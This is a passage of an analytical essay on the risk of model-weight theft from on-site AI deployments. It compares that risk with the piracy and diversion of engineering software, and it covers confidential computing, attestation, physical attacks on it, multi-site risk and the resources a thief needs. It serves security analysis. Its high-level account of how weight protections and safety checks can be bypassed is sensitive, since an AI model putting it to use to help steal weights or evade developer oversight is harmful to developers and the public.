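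This reasoning is sound for a check of that kind, but the precedent involves less cracking than it seems to. The Chinese military university that used Cadence's tools had genuine licences under a false name. Most of the routes that Russian arms plants used also depended on somebody approving a sale or a support request. The record is therefore better evidence that states get around licence controls than that they crack them, which should worry an AI developer just as much.

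Recent research offers some improvements on the simple check. *CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes a file format that encrypts each block of weights with its own key, so that a copied file won't load by itself. But the weights are decrypted in the user's own Python environment and then sit in the computer's memory in readable form, where whoever controls the computer can presumably get at them. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying licensed weights to a single device with security hardware, such as Apple's Secure Enclave. That would be a stronger form of the machine-locked licence in Solid Edge, and the paper describes the idea as new.

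Theft also does different damage in the two industries. Autodesk survived decades of widespread piracy in Russia, because each pirated copy cost it at most one sale. If an AI developer fears that a model could help somebody build weapons, a single stolen copy is enough. The useful number is then the chance that at least one site loses the weights. With $n$ sites, each with the same independent yearly chance $p$ of a theft, it is

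$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ were 1%, to pick a figure purely for illustration, the yearly chance would be about 10% with ten sites and about 63% with a hundred. Real sites aren't independent either, since a flaw in hardware they all use would expose them all at once. Good security at a strict bank would not protect a weaker site.

### A terabyte that needs no updates

The weights are easy to carry. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up

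$$10^{12} \times 1 \text{ byte} = 1 \text{ terabyte}$$

which fits on one ordinary disk. It is 50 times the 20 gigabytes of a defence contractor's data that Li took to Saipan, but only about a thirtieth of the 31.5 terabytes that the Mabna Institute allegedly stole from universities and others. Size does help a defender who limits how fast data can leave the building. At one megabit per second, sending a terabyte would take about three months, long enough for somebody to notice. It doesn't help against a person who can walk out with a disk.

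A stolen model also keeps working, because unlike a cracked chip-design tool, it does not have to stay compatible with anyone else's files. The same weights on the same servers will do the same computation in ten years, provided the thief also has the code that runs them. In this respect weights are more like PRODAS, which an engineer can use for years without any contact with its maker.

Model weights are also unusually complete. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that the techniques behind a model are scattered through code, documents and people's heads, whereas the weights are a single digital object. Somebody who steals the weights has the whole finished product but not what is needed to train the next model, much as a copy of CATIA doesn't come with Dassault's source code.

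### Keeping the key from the owner of the machine

The strongest objection to the argument from precedent is that confidential computing could protect the weights. The hardware keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Without it, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the weights are unencrypted in the server's memory while the model runs. Anyone with physical access or enough control over the operating system can read them.

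With it, the developer delivers the weights encrypted. Usually, the server's processor records which software it has loaded and signs that record with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The developer checks the signature and the record, and if they show the approved software on genuine hardware, releases the decryption key into a protected part of the memory. The customer never handles the key.

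Engineering software has no equivalent step, so a customer can change the code that checks the licence. In a confidential-computing system, changed code would produce a different record, and the developer would not release the key. The customer would therefore have to break the chip's security, which is much harder than editing a program.

Confidential computing also avoids the slowness that makes stronger cryptographic methods impractical. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that, after changes to software and settings, a model runs almost as fast with the protection as without. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compared the alternatives and concluded that trusted hardware is the only pragmatic way to protect a running model. Other manufacturers have similar features. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026)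 explains that even administrators of IBM's LinuxONE servers can't obtain the keys to the protected memory. This would also help protect against a dishonest employee of an honest customer.

Academic researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection in some of the confidential-computing hardware then on sale. This matters more when the server is on a customer's premises than when it is in a cloud company's locked building, because the customer can open the cabinet whenever they like.

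Researchers also disagree about how much the protection covers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* says that it keeps the weights encrypted throughout, including in the memory of the AI chips. *CloakLM* (2026) says that confidential computing protects data on the move but doesn't make it harder to reconstruct a model from weights already in that memory. Emphasising this gap helps *CloakLM*'s case for its own remedy, which scatters the weights around the memory. The remedy assumes that the model's owner controls the software on the chips, which might not hold if a state had taken over the whole site.

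With confidential computing, extracting the weights takes a well-equipped laboratory, where otherwise a hobbyist might manage it. This is a large gain against most of the attackers in RAND's ranking, but it is uncertain how much it helps against the most capable ones.

### Few customers, and how well vendors can know them

Thousands of firms buy CAD programs, often through dealers, whereas an AI developer can start with a handful of customers and examine each. Amazon's announcement named only three interested organisations: Akbank, the Brazilian legal-technology company Forlex and Brazil's state oil company, Petrobras, which was still exploring the idea, according to Infobae. AWS normally needs three to six months to install the equipment once a suitable data centre is ready, according to Business Quarter. A front company with an invented address, like Cadence's customer in Changsha, would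 find it hard to host a room full of AWS servers.

Visits to a customer are useful only if the visitors report what they see. Cadence's technicians worked on the Chinese military university's campus, yet the sales continued. AWS's staff will probably have a better view of their customers than Cadence's compliance team had, because AWS operates the equipment itself. It is harder to say whether they would be more willing to lose a large contract.

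Vetting also covers a customer only as it is on the day of the sale. Siemens' Russian buyers were mostly lawful customers until the political situation changed in 2022. AWS says that an AI Factory can serve government agencies in a national AI programme, so the customer may be a state. If that state later came under sanctions, AWS could stop managing the servers but probably couldn't get them back, because they would be on the state's territory and subject to its courts.

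Weights may be easier to steal from the developer than from the customer's building. The FAR.AI speaker said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own computers and laptops, but expected this to become rarer. Arrow Tech lost PRODAS through its own network. Refusing on-site customers would not protect a developer from theft through its own computers or network.

### What the thief still needs

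A cracked copy of SOLIDWORKS runs on an ordinary workstation, but a large model needs servers with specialised AI chips. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) also lists expensive storage, memory and networking gear, and engineers to keep it all running. Amazon says the computing capacity is scarce even for companies that can buy it openly. The most advanced chips are also under American export controls, which a Russian or Iranian thief would have to evade.

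Getting the hardware to run a stolen model is a real obstacle for a whole country, but a much smaller one for a single institute. Google Cloud says that its on-site service scales from a single server to hundreds of racks, and the report on Cirrascale describes Gemini running on one server. If that is enough for a paying customer's office, it would be enough for a weapons laboratory. Russian arms plants have imported machine tools weighing several tonnes through Turkey and China, and these are harder to move than a server.

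Newer models will overtake a stolen one, although the available evidence doesn't show how quickly. How much this matters to the thief depends on what the model is used for. A company selling an AI service based on last year's model would soon lose customers to its rivals. A laboratory that wants help with one kind of calculation can keep using a model that does it well enough, just as Russian engineers have kept using the 2021 and 2022 versions of Western programs. The argument that a stolen model will become outdated also assumes that the thief steals only once. According to DonanımHaber, AWS will add new Claude models to customers' sites as they reach its cloud regions, so a state with lasting access to one site could steal each new model as it arrives.

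Free models reduce the benefit of stealing closed ones. GitLab's list of models for isolated networks includes GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7, all from Chinese developers. A Chinese military laboratory can already run these lawfully on its own machines, so stealing a closed model would gain it only whatever extra ability that model has. Russian engineers similarly had Russian alternatives to Western simulation software, but these could replace only some of its functions.

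| | Installed engineering program | Weights of a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief must copy | The program, which every customer has in full | The weights, about a terabyte for a trillion parameters, and the code that runs them |
| What the thief must defeat | A licence check on a machine the user controls | With confidential computing, hardware that withholds the key from the machine's owner; without it, only limits on access |
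| What the thief still needs | An ordinary workstation, and sometimes help with installation | Servers with AI chips and engineers to run them |
| How fast the copy ages | Over years for CAD; perhaps within months for advanced chip design | It goes on working, but loses value as newer and free models overtake it |

### Using a model without copying it

Confidential computing prevents the customer from reading the weights, but it doesn't by itself prevent the customer from using them. A sanctioned company with a working server would be in much the same position as a Russian plant with a perpetual Siemens licence. On a connected site such as an AWS AI Factory, the vendor could presumably shut the service down from outside. On an air-gapped site, the vendor would need to have planned ahead, for example by issuing keys that expire. Otherwise the model would run until the hardware failed or lost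 power. According to the report on Cirrascale, the model disappears when the server is unplugged, so the customer would need a new key after every restart and might lose the use of the model at the first power cut.

A customer in this position could do less with the model than a thief who had readable weights. The customer couldn't move the model to another site or copy it for other institutes. In Anthropic's design, the automated safety checks run on site with the model, so the customer would still face them, whereas the thief could run the model without them.

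For ordinary work, a government laboratory may not need the weights. It could open a cloud account through a shell company, much as some Russians used Claude although Anthropic doesn't offer it in Russia. A false account is cheaper than an attack on a chip and comes with the newest model, but the developer may read the requests, refuse them or close the account. The state-backed users with the strongest reason to steal weights are therefore those whose requests a developer would refuse or who must keep their requests secret.
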